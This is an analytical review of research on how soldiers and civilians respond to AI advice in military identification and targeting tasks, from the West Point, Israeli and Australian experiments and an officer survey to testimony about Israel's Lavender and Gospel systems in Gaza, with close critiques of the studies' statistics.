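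Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also report estimates of 8.3% and 18.2%, which they adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. These estimates are about twice as high because they include only rounds in which the AI was wrong, not because of the adjustment. If the AI was wrong in half of the rounds, the unadjusted rates for those rounds are 8% for cadets (20 of 258) and 18% for civilians (143 of 796).

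The second pair better describes the danger to someone a system has mislabelled, because it gives the chance that the user adopts the wrong label. The first pair would change if the system became more accurate, even if its users behaved as before.

By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even after accounting for each person contributing several rounds. However, the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for their adjusted estimate runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

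### The reported aversion rates

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever helped the cadets resist wrong advice had not made them more willing to take correct advice. Neither conclusion is reliable, because their measure of aversion seems to include people who agreed with the AI.

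The paper defines following advice as switching to it and aversion as rejecting correct advice. The analysis seems to mistakenly count people as averse when the AI agreed with their correct first answer, although they had no reason to switch. The paper describes selecting cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which should be only about half of the easy rounds with AI advice, but the number of rounds suggests that the analysis includes all of them. The 702 civilians each had five easy rounds, and about 45% of all their rounds had an AI adviser. That makes about 1,580 easy rounds with AI advice, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 519, close to the reported 516.

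The count of averse civilians also supports this. Kahn and colleagues classified 718 rounds as aversion, and the AI was right in only about 796 rounds. If all 718 were real disagreements, civilians' first answers would have been wrong in at least 90% of the rounds in which the AI was right, compared with half if they had guessed. Neither the paper nor its appendix explains how the analysis treated people who already agreed with the AI, or reports them separately.

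Under this measure, someone who identified every aircraft correctly and never needed to switch would count as "averse" in 50% of rounds, as would someone who never read the advice. The two groups' rates, 44% and 45%, are both close to that maximum, so their similarity is weak evidence about distrust. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, but someone who agrees with the AI has not rejected its advice.

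The same problem affects the measure of automation bias in the opposite direction. If a civilian's first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it, the civilian did not switch and so would not count as biased. The paper does not report how often first answers were right in the real rounds, so the table uses practice scores as a rough substitute. Civilians got 52% of the practice aircraft right and cadets got 77%. The table also assumes that the AI was right in half of the rounds.

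| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched to wrong advice, share of all rounds (as reported)** | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| **Switched to wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice** | 18% | 8% |
| **Switched to wrong advice, share of rounds in which it contradicted a right answer** | 35% | 10% |
| **Did not switch to right advice, share of all rounds (as reported)** | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| **Did not switch to right advice, share of rounds with right advice** | 90% | 89% |
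| **Did not switch to right advice, share of rounds in which it contradicted a wrong answer** | 80% | 51% |

On these estimates, the cadets gave up far fewer right answers and accepted more corrections. That would contradict the paper's finding that the two groups were equally averse.

The estimates depend heavily on the practice scores. The 52% figure for civilians is probably too low, because it implies that they followed wrong advice more readily than right advice. They may have improved with practice. If both groups' first answers were right in 65% of the real rounds, civilians and cadets would have rejected nearly the same share of the corrections they needed (72% and 68%). Cadets were harder to mislead under either assumption. Kahn and colleagues could settle whether cadets were also more open to correction by counting only the rounds in which the AI contradicted a first answer.

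An experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The West Point aversion rates do not independently support that result.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. All cadets learn about military decision-making and working with AI, and they scored higher than the civilians on every measure of AI background. Thirty-three of the 236 answered both quiz questions correctly.

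Cadets also had more nuanced opinions of AI than civilians did. They were more likely to call it exciting and beneficial, but also more likely to call it dangerous. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than people, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in training, whether it was a human or an AI. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' behavior as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on tested advisers is a good habit, but it could not have improved the cadets' accuracy here, because both kinds of adviser were right half the time.

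The two groups differed in many other ways. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the civilians, and 59% of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36% of the civilians. The civilians came from nine countries. They took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and Kahn and colleagues accept that exposure to new AI tools in between explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. They argue that the comparison is still valid because matching wings and tails requires no knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but three years of using chatbots and seeing their mistakes could easily change whether people accept an AI's correction.

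Skill at the task could also explain the difference between the groups. By the formula above, people who are right more often should give in less often, whatever they think of AI. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice aircraft measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may have missed some differences in skill.

AI knowledge does not explain the result very well either. Once the analysis accounted for whether a person was a cadet, neither background in AI nor opinions about it significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. Training may still have an effect, because nearly all the things that set West Point apart occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A better test would give the task to the same cadets before and after a course on AI, or compare cadets who have taken the course with others assigned to take it later.

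The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the study, which did not test any training. The article also calls the adviser a chatbot, although participants only read a short message giving a verdict on the aircraft. In the article, Horowitz said that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets were also volunteers, and 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey. The people reading a real target list may be experienced sergeants and officers in their forties, who could behave quite differently.

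### Advice that people can check

The studies are easier to compare by how often people gave up a right answer when wrong advice contradicted it. Students in the robot experiment did so about 53% of the time. In the aircraft task, civilians did so roughly 28% to 35% of the time, depending on how accurate they were at first, and cadets about 10%.

One likely reason for the difference is that people in the easy aircraft rounds were better able to check the advice. They had seen the identifying features and had a guide to them, while the robot's partners had only a fading memory of a symbol. Participants in the robot experiment also gave in more when they were unsure. In the laboratory, those who kept a disputed judgement had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, and those who reversed had rated theirs at 49. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of checking because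 the studies differed in too many other ways. For example, the laboratory robot spoke and gestured, and it objected again if a participant overruled it.

Australian simulations of battlefield decisions fit the same pattern. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked participants to shoot or hold fire, with or without software that labelled the objects on their screen. In simple scenes, where people felt confident in what they saw, the labels had no significant influence on their choices. This is reassuring for cases where the labels are wrong, but it also means that correct labels did not help. A related article published by the Australian Army Research Centre suggests that people may give such information no consideration at all.

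An analyst with a long target list may be in a situation more like that of the robot's partners than that of someone looking at a clear picture of an aircraft. If the only evidence for a target is a score that software calculated from phone records, the analyst has no wing shape to compare with a guide. The low error rate at West Point should therefore not be assumed to apply to outputs that a person cannot check by looking.

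### Missed threats, fatigue and blame

All three main studies measured commission errors, but none could measure omission errors because the adviser never stayed silent about a threat. In the aircraft task, rounds without advice ended after the first answer.

Researchers could fill this gap with a sonar task like the one in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. Participants played a naval commander who looked for mines in images from an unmanned submarine, with help from software that sometimes missed a mine. Using this design, researchers can compare how often people overlook a mine that the software also missed with how often they overlook one when working alone.

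A 12-minute survey also cannot reproduce fatigue. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment in which participants looked for undersea threats using software that pointed out possible targets. They relied on the software to a reasonable degree, whether or not they were tired. But it did not improve their performance at times of day when they were alert, and they became more confident in their false alarms when they were tired. A tired operator's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a reported threat is real.

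None of the participants in the three main studies faced any consequences for a wrong answer. The cadets could earn a bonus worth 0.1% of their course points for finishing the survey, regardless of their accuracy. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, commanders who follow their own judgement and are wrong may be called negligent or reckless, while those who follow the AI and are wrong can say that they used the most advanced tool available. The cadets didn't risk such blame by overruling the algorithm, so the experiment may understate how often they would follow wrong advice on duty.

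## Experiments and surveys on soldiers' willingness to act on AI advice

Unlike the aircraft task, the decision whether to strike a house with an enemy fighter and several civilians inside has no known right answer. For such decisions, researchers usually measure willingness, meaning how often soldiers approve a strike that software recommends, or how much they say they would trust the software. Soldiers in these studies were mostly cautious about AI, but cautious soldiers may reject good recommendations as readily as bad ones.

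### A replica of a targeting system

The largest of the studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa built a close replica of a real decision-support system for military targeting. They then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

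Participants decided whether to approve possible strikes. Some received target intelligence from the software and others from human analysts. According to *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa page about the project, officers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because AI has limits and it is unclear who is responsible for its mistakes.

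Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. If both groups saw the same facts about the same strike, the difference must come from what participants believed about the source.

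The second experiment tested whether more information would change this. Its scenarios included three pieces of source data, according to a reader who summarised the paper in the comments on Schneier on Security. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the groups. The abstract makes a weaker claim, describing reduced aversion and "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations.

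The same reader lists personal traits associated with higher approval, including vengefulness towards the adversary and conservative politics. Men also approved more strikes than women. An approval rate therefore partly measures how much a person wants to strike, whatever the source of the intelligence. Comparing two similar groups removes most of this problem, but neither group's approval rate on its own is a measure of trust.

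### What a lower approval rate can show

Soldiers who approve fewer of a system's recommendations may or may not be catching its errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that soldiers approve 700 when they come from a human officer but only 600 when they come from software. The table shows three ways this could happen. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Right recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations approved | Errors among approvals |
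|---|---|---|---|
| **Human officer** | 630 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 10% |
| **Software, extra rejections fall at random** | 540 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 10% |
| **Software, soldiers catch many errors** | 580 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 3.3% |
| **Software, extra rejections are all of good recommendations** | 530 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 11.7% |

Soldiers approve 60% of the software's recommendations in all three cases, so researchers can distinguish the cases only by including known errors in the test. Without such errors, the Israeli result shows that soldiers were more reluctant to act on advice from software than from people, but not that they could spot a bad target.

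Shereshevsky also reports that the study found no evidence of automation bias. In this kind of comparison, automation bias would show up as higher approval for software than for human analysts, so the experiment could miss soldiers relying too much on both. If they approved 95% of the human recommendations and 90% of the software's without checking any of them, the experiment would record algorithm aversion.

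The word "aversion" is also accurate only if the software is at least as reliable as the officer. A soldier with good reason to think the software makes more mistakes should approve fewer of its targets, especially when a mistake would kill many civilians.

The effect of the source data is also unclear. The gap could have closed because participants approved more of the software's recommendations, fewer of the human analysts', or both. More approval of the software would be an improvement only if its recommendations were sound, since explanations can also make wrong advice convincing. The source data also seems to have appeared only in the second experiment, in which case other differences between the experiments could have contributed to the change. Another reader on Schneier on Security objected that an analyst who can see some of a system's inputs still cannot tell whether it has withheld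 others.

### Australian trainees with correct and wrong labels

In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues studied labels on a gunner's screen with trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The task had right answers, so the study measured correctness as well as willingness to act.

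Each trainee watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a person appeared and eventually produced an object. In one set of clips, the object was a rifle or a camera, and the person wore military or civilian clothes. In the other set, the object was a gun or a phone, and the person was a man or a woman. Each clip had a correct label, a wrong label or no label. The right decision was to shoot anyone who produced a weapon and no one else.

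In the first round, with 54 trainees, the researchers found that labels had no effect. They suspected that the objects were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 new trainees.

| Share of correct decisions | Clear clips | Blurred clips |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label** | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| **No label** | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| **Wrong label** | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper presents these figures as results for the rifle and camera clips alone, but they average to its totals for all clips.)

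Labels had no statistically significant effect in either round, although an earlier pilot study had suggested some influence. The samples were too small to rule out an effect that would matter in combat. Each figure for the blurred clips rests on 108 decisions, so trainees with wrong labels outscored those with correct labels by just three decisions. If every decision is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of a correct label over a wrong one is roughly −5 to +11 percentage points for the clear clips and −15 to +9 for the blurred ones.

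The object in the person's hand mattered far more. For clear clips of a person in military clothing with a wrong label, the researchers' model estimates that trainees made the right decision 94% of the time when the person held a rifle, but only 32% of the time when the person held a camera. In the other 68% of camera cases, they shot. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think the camera's unusual shape confused them. A correct label would have been most useful in the camera clips, but the model estimates only the average effect of labels, so it cannot show whether they helped more with the camera than with other objects.

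The trainees were reluctant to rely on the labels. The paper also describes them as hesitant to pull the trigger, but its own numbers suggest the opposite. It reports that in the clear clips they were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% when they should have fired. Half of the clips showed weapons, so these rates would give an overall score of 82.5%, but the trainees scored 77.6%. The figures fit much better if 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of the shots were right. In that case, nearly a third of the shots hit someone holding a camera or a phone.

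Many trainees said afterwards that they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed a mistake. This was sensible, because half of the labels were wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use labels that are right 80% of the time, which would better test whether people come to rely on them too much. Some trainees also found the clips slow and felt no urgency, so they had time to look for themselves.

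The trainees' accounts of how the labels affected them did not match their results very well. After blurred clips with a wrong label, 45% said the label had affected their decision negatively and 22% said positively, yet the trainees' accuracy was about the same as with no label. They also remained very confident when they were wrong, and were more confident with the blurred clips than with the clear ones, despite making more mistakes.

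### Features that American officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged between 36 and 55, about their trust in military AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment in which each officer rated nine versions of an invented military technology that used AI. The versions varied at random in nine features, such as the technology's purpose, its precision and the number of civilians it killed.

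The officers gave ratings from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the features vary independently, each one's effect is roughly the difference between two average ratings. Systems with the highest precision averaged 0.70 and those with the lowest averaged 0.59, so greater precision added 0.11.

Civilian deaths had the largest effect. The average rating was 0.47 for systems that killed the most civilians, 0.31 below the rating for systems that killed the fewest. One officer said they would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Officers also gave higher ratings to systems that contributed more to the mission and to those that collected intelligence rather than carried out strikes.

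Officers trusted systems that shared control with a person more than either fully autonomous or manually operated ones. Trust averaged 0.68 for shared control and 0.59 for full autonomy. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the system carried out strikes. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but accepted that AI would be a big part of the future.

Regulation also raised trust. Trust was only slightly higher under international oversight, which Lushenko emphasises, than under American oversight (0.67 compared with 0.66), and the difference was not statistically significant. It made little difference whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China or Russia also had it.

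Lushenko had previously studied cadets' attitudes to AI with the philosopher Robert Sparrow. According to Lushenko's summary, the cadets were also unwilling to leave decisions entirely to machines, and they distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI that advises leaders on strategy. The later survey of officers separates these two uses less clearly. Lushenko presents it as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers read about an army using "a new AI-enabled military technology" in a large war, so many of them could have pictured a weapon instead of an adviser to senior leaders.

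### Stated trust and actual use

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. The survey, however, recorded officers' ratings and did not require them to use any technology. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance implies that a soldier can distrust a system and still follow its advice.

Lushenko acknowledges that officers may have to adopt AI if their superiors tell them to, and junior analysts have even less choice. People may also rely on a system because they see colleagues doing so. Many people in a headquarters could therefore approve most of what its targeting software recommends, even if they would rate the software poorly.

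Each description in the survey also gave the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, which an operator cannot know in advance. The officers were therefore judging a technology by its results. An operator sees at most an estimate of civilian harm, which may come from the same software. Officers who say they would distrust a system that killed many civilians may still approve its next strike if the screen shows a low estimate.

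Even as a measure of attitudes, the ratings do not show strong distrust. The deadliest systems scored 0.47, or about 2.9 on the original scale, where 3 is the midpoint. This score averages versions with different levels of precision, autonomy and oversight, some of which made the system look better. Still, it is a fairly mild judgement on a technology that one officer described as capable of killing between 1,000 and 2,000 civilians.

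Brookings' *Trust but verify* warns that low trust may slow the approval of targets. A survey cannot measure this delay, because an officer who gives a system a low rating might reject its recommendations, spend longer checking them or approve them anyway.

### Rubber-stamping and wartime conditions

Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars have assumed automation bias in targeting without evidence for it. They often expect human judgement to become "little more than a rubber stamp", while research on other high-risk decisions has found that people are often reluctant to rely on machines. The Israeli experiments seriously challenge that assumption because they involved many military personnel and used a realistic interface. The West Point cadets seldom switched to wrong advice, which is further evidence against it. Lushenko likewise thinks the officers' answers contradict claims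 that service members defer uncritically to machines.

These studies make it hard to argue that soldiers defer to AI simply because it is AI, but they are weaker evidence about what soldiers do after approving hundreds of targets. Shereshevsky calls the Israeli work a single study with clear limitations and wants research on the conditions that increase or decrease reliance on AI.

Soldiers might respond to AI advice very differently in war than in a survey. Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. One reader on Schneier on Security wondered whether knowing that researchers were studying them changed the Israeli participants' behavior, since press reports describe very quick approvals of targets from Lavender. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the Israeli military has used AI there more for speed than for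 accuracy.

US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited by Georgia Tech (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds, although many people work on targets at the same time and could have prepared some of them before the war. An officer in an experiment who is wary of a recommendation can reject it without consequences, but in a headquarters working at that pace, the same officer may have to explain the rejection to a superior and find another target.

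Pressure may make reluctant soldiers compliant, but this is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it with the replica from the Israeli study. They could give some officers ten minutes per target and others 20 seconds, give some a long queue, and include targets the researchers know to be wrong. If hurried officers approved more recommendations from both software and human analysts, the gap in approval rates might stay the same while the officers approved many more wrong targets.

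Officers' reluctance to act on AI advice may also do little to limit the total number of strikes. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany point out that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and that armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or attack every target. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 60% of the analysts' targets and only 30% of the software's, approved strikes would still rise from 60 to 5,475.

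## Testimony about Israeli target-recommendation systems in Gaza

The soldiers in the Israeli experiment were wary of strikes that software recommended, but some intelligence officers who used such software in Gaza say they approved bombing a person after checking little more than the person's sex. The Israeli military says its procedures forbid this.

The war in Gaza followed the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. Most of the public evidence about two Israeli systems, Lavender and the Gospel, comes from two journalists. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) is based on interviews with six intelligence officers, conducted for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) draws on documents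 and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. The Washington Post published it in December 2024, and the NZ Herald reprinted it.

### What the systems show their users

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender learns the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searches for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises the score, and so does changing phones or addresses often. Anyone who scores above a threshold the army chose becomes a potential target.

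The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and sites as targets. Dwoskin describes hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other targets. One searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket.

Two other programs were reportedly used later in the process, one to find a person and one to estimate how many civilians were nearby.

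| Software | Output | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lavender** | A score for each person and a list of those above the threshold | An intelligence analyst, who should check that the person is a lawful target |
| **The Gospel** | Coordinates of a suspected military site | An analyst vets the site and a senior officer adds it to a bank of targets |
| **Where's Daddy?** | An alert that a listed person has entered the family home | A targeting officer, who marks the house for bombing |
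| **Occupancy estimate** | A red, yellow or green light for a building | A commander, who decides whether to bomb |

A soldier told Dwoskin that his unit estimated how many people were in a district by counting phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided that estimate by the district's usual population. If the result was 25% or less, buildings in the district turned green. The green light would be easy to misread because the count could miss people without phones. If 4,000 people normally lived in a district and the software counted 1,000, its buildings would be green even if another 1,000 children without phones were there. One house could also be full while its neighbours stood empty. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

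Analysts could double-click a recommendation to see the information behind it, but senior commanders received reports that did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former senior official was not sure that the people preparing the reports knew either.

### What the six officers described

All six of Abraham's sources had served in the war and used AI to generate targets or worked closely with people who did. He identifies some by letter. A. served in a target operation room, B. was a senior officer who used Lavender, and C. used several of the automated programs.

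The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces much of their testimony. They said that in earlier wars, an officer who wanted to target someone at home had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior militant, find the address and establish when the person was there. This was feasible for a few dozen people. After 7 October the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing could be targeted at home, whatever their rank, though it had not routinely tracked the junior ones. About two weeks into the war, it allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen a person. Four of the six said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people.

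Only B. gave the 20-second figure. He said he spent that long on each target, handled dozens a day and checked only that the person was a man, which he could tell from a voice. A strike still needed a separate examination of the expected harm to civilians. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The reasoning behind this check was that the armed groups have no women in their ranks, so any woman on the list had to be a mistake. But the check could not catch men listed by mistake. If 100 of every 1,000 people on a list were there by mistake and 20 of those were women, removing the women would lower the error rate only from 10% to 8.2%.

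It is unclear how many of the 37,000 the army attacked. Ben Daniel (2026) reports in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets of all kinds by 10 November 2023. It therefore could not have struck most of the 37,000 by then. The officers also disagree about dates. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but according to the other accounts, the army had barely approved automatic use of the lists by then.

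### Where the 10% error rate comes from

Before the army approved the lists, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The 10% error rate is therefore a share of the people flagged, which is the more favourable of the two meanings of "90% accurate". If that rate held for all 37,000 people flagged, 3,700 would have been wrongly marked.

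That estimate is probably too low, because the threshold varied. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the number of people marked changed with the threshold. Suppose the original threshold gave 20,000 names, 90% of them right, and a lower one added 17,000 names, 60% of them right. (This split is invented.) The full list would be 76% right and contain 8,800 mistakes, and the sample result would apply only to the original 20,000 names.

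The result also depends on what counted as a correct answer. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of systems like Lavender into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. The testimony describes errors at each stage. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives", an error about who may lawfully be attacked. The software also misclassified police officers and militants' relatives whose communications resembled a militant's. When a militant gave his phone to a son or brother, the software could follow it to the wrong man, which B. said accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. If the staff who checked the sample used the same phone records, they could easily have missed these cases.

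### The military's reply and the Washington Post's findings

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says it is completely false that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. In its account, last updated in October 2026, an analyst must independently examine each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also says that inclusion in Lavender cannot by itself make someone a target. In a 2024 reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" and denied using AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

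This last denial is hard to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he stressed, as the IDF does, that people make the final decision. Three people also described Lavender's scores to Dwoskin.

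The IDF and the officers may be describing different things when they discuss the checks, since the IDF mostly cites what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did. They dispute whether anyone examined each recommendation after the system produced it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that such tools could be a useful start to targeting work if enough analysts did so.

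Dwoskin's reporting suggests that practice varied. Vetting took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and the army cut this to one when the war began. One person thought it acceptable to halve the work in wartime, but said that "they sometimes cut all the work". Some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all, and at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

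Kahn and colleagues conclude that early reports of decisions within seconds were likely incorrect, citing Dwoskin's article in a footnote. The article is evidence against the claim that the whole army took 20 seconds per decision, but it supports the claim that some units checked only the target's sex, which takes seconds. Dwoskin's and Abraham's sources are anonymous and could overlap, so the two investigations may not be fully independent. RUSI notes that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

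Staff shortages do not fully explain the short checks. Dwoskin reports that the target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If 100 of them had vetted people for eight hours a day, they could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 people and finished in about 23 days. At 20 seconds each, they would have finished in about two hours. The staff also had to vet the Gospel's sites, but the army could have accepted a slower supply of targets.

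### Three explanations of quick approval

An operator may approve a target in seconds because of automation bias, or may have doubts but follow orders to accept the list. Commanders may also know roughly how often the software is wrong and decide to accept those errors. The record would show the same quick approval in all three cases.

The testimony offers some support for each. B. said that officers stopped checking for other mistakes after finding that Lavender was right most of the time, which resembles the feedback loop that Lee and See describe. He also trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Other sources said the army in effect asked them to treat Lavender's decision as an order. Another said "mistakes were treated statistically", and one who defended the practice thought a junior militant was not worth an officer's time.

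| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| **The operator over-trusts** | Operators put the error rate well below its true level, and approve known errors in tests even when they have time and permission to reject them |
| **The operator follows an order** | Written instructions to accept the list, a sudden drop in checking time when they arrive, and approvals by operators who recorded doubts |
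| **The policy tolerates known error** | Minutes in which commanders discuss the error rate, thresholds that fall when targets run short, and lighter checks for less important targets |

The army has not released such records. In the officers' accounts, orders and policy seem to explain more of the reliance on Lavender than the operators' trust does. The fullest reliance began with an official approval, and the threshold fell because of pressure for more targets, not because of anyone's view of the software's reliability. Officers also reserved careful checks for targets who were senior commanders. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, similarly told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, the fault lay in the rules people had set.

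This would also fit the replica experiment, whose participants had no orders to accept the software's advice.

The explanations are also compatible. Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, argues that operators under time pressure defer to the software while the army adjusts its thresholds to widen the definition of a threat. He calls the human in the loop an alibi for killing on a large scale. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, likewise warn that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort human oversight. Commanders can over-trust software too. If they relied on the 90% result after lowering the threshold, they were accepting an error rate they had not measured.

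Another limit set by commanders may have mattered even more to civilians. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Dwoskin cites similar figures from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation that collects soldiers' testimony. The IDF denies using such categories and says it assesses every strike individually.

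If the army made 100 strikes with a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike, and ten of the targets were wrongly identified men, up to 1,500 bystanders could die. Removing every wrong target would spare the ten men and at most 150 bystanders, while lowering the limit to five would spare up to 1,000. The bystander figures are upper bounds, since many strikes would kill fewer people than the limit allows. A better display or a more sceptical analyst would not have changed the limit. B. said the army lowered it to five for a time, which made attacks much harder because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home.

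In September 2026 the German news site netzpolitik.org reported on an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the site interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about the consequences of such systems.

### More targets and less restraint

Shereshevsky and Shany's concern about restraint would remain even if analysts read every output correctly and every strike were lawful. Armed forces leave some lawful targets alone for moral or practical reasons, and others only because staff cannot find them fast enough. Target-recommendation software removes the limit on speed. The effect should be greatest in a war between bitter enemies, where the other reasons for holding back are weak.

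Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the software produced 100 a day. Ben Daniel adds that, by Israel's own figures, Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, so the daily rate was about three times as high.

The Israeli military says the Gospel has reduced civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Civilian deaths per strike could fall while total civilian deaths rise. If better intelligence halved the deaths per strike but the army made three times as many strikes, the total would be 50% higher. Fourteen months into the war, Dwoskin quoted Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, whom the IDF briefed on its AI in 2021, arguing that finding targets faster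 shortens a war and so saves lives.

A better reply is that a determined government might cause as much destruction without the software. Shereshevsky treats this as an open question. Ben Daniel, who thinks AI made killing on this scale possible, recounts a relevant cabinet exchange. Two days into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi said the army did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings.

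The exchange, which the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth reported, can be used to argue either that a shortage of approved targets would have limited the bombing or that it would not. Netanyahu was apparently willing to bomb without approved targets, so a shortage might not have restrained him for long. But Halevi treated the shortage as a reason for not having struck more, and according to Dwoskin, the Gospel later refilled the target bank when it ran low, so the campaign continued without a break. Records of how many strikes the army made on days when approved targets were scarce would help settle the question.

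Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. Israeli military officials, who had long disputed the ministry's counts, reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000 in January 2026. Neither figure separates fighters from civilians, or strikes that began with a software recommendation from other strikes, so the totals cannot settle whether the testimony is accurate.

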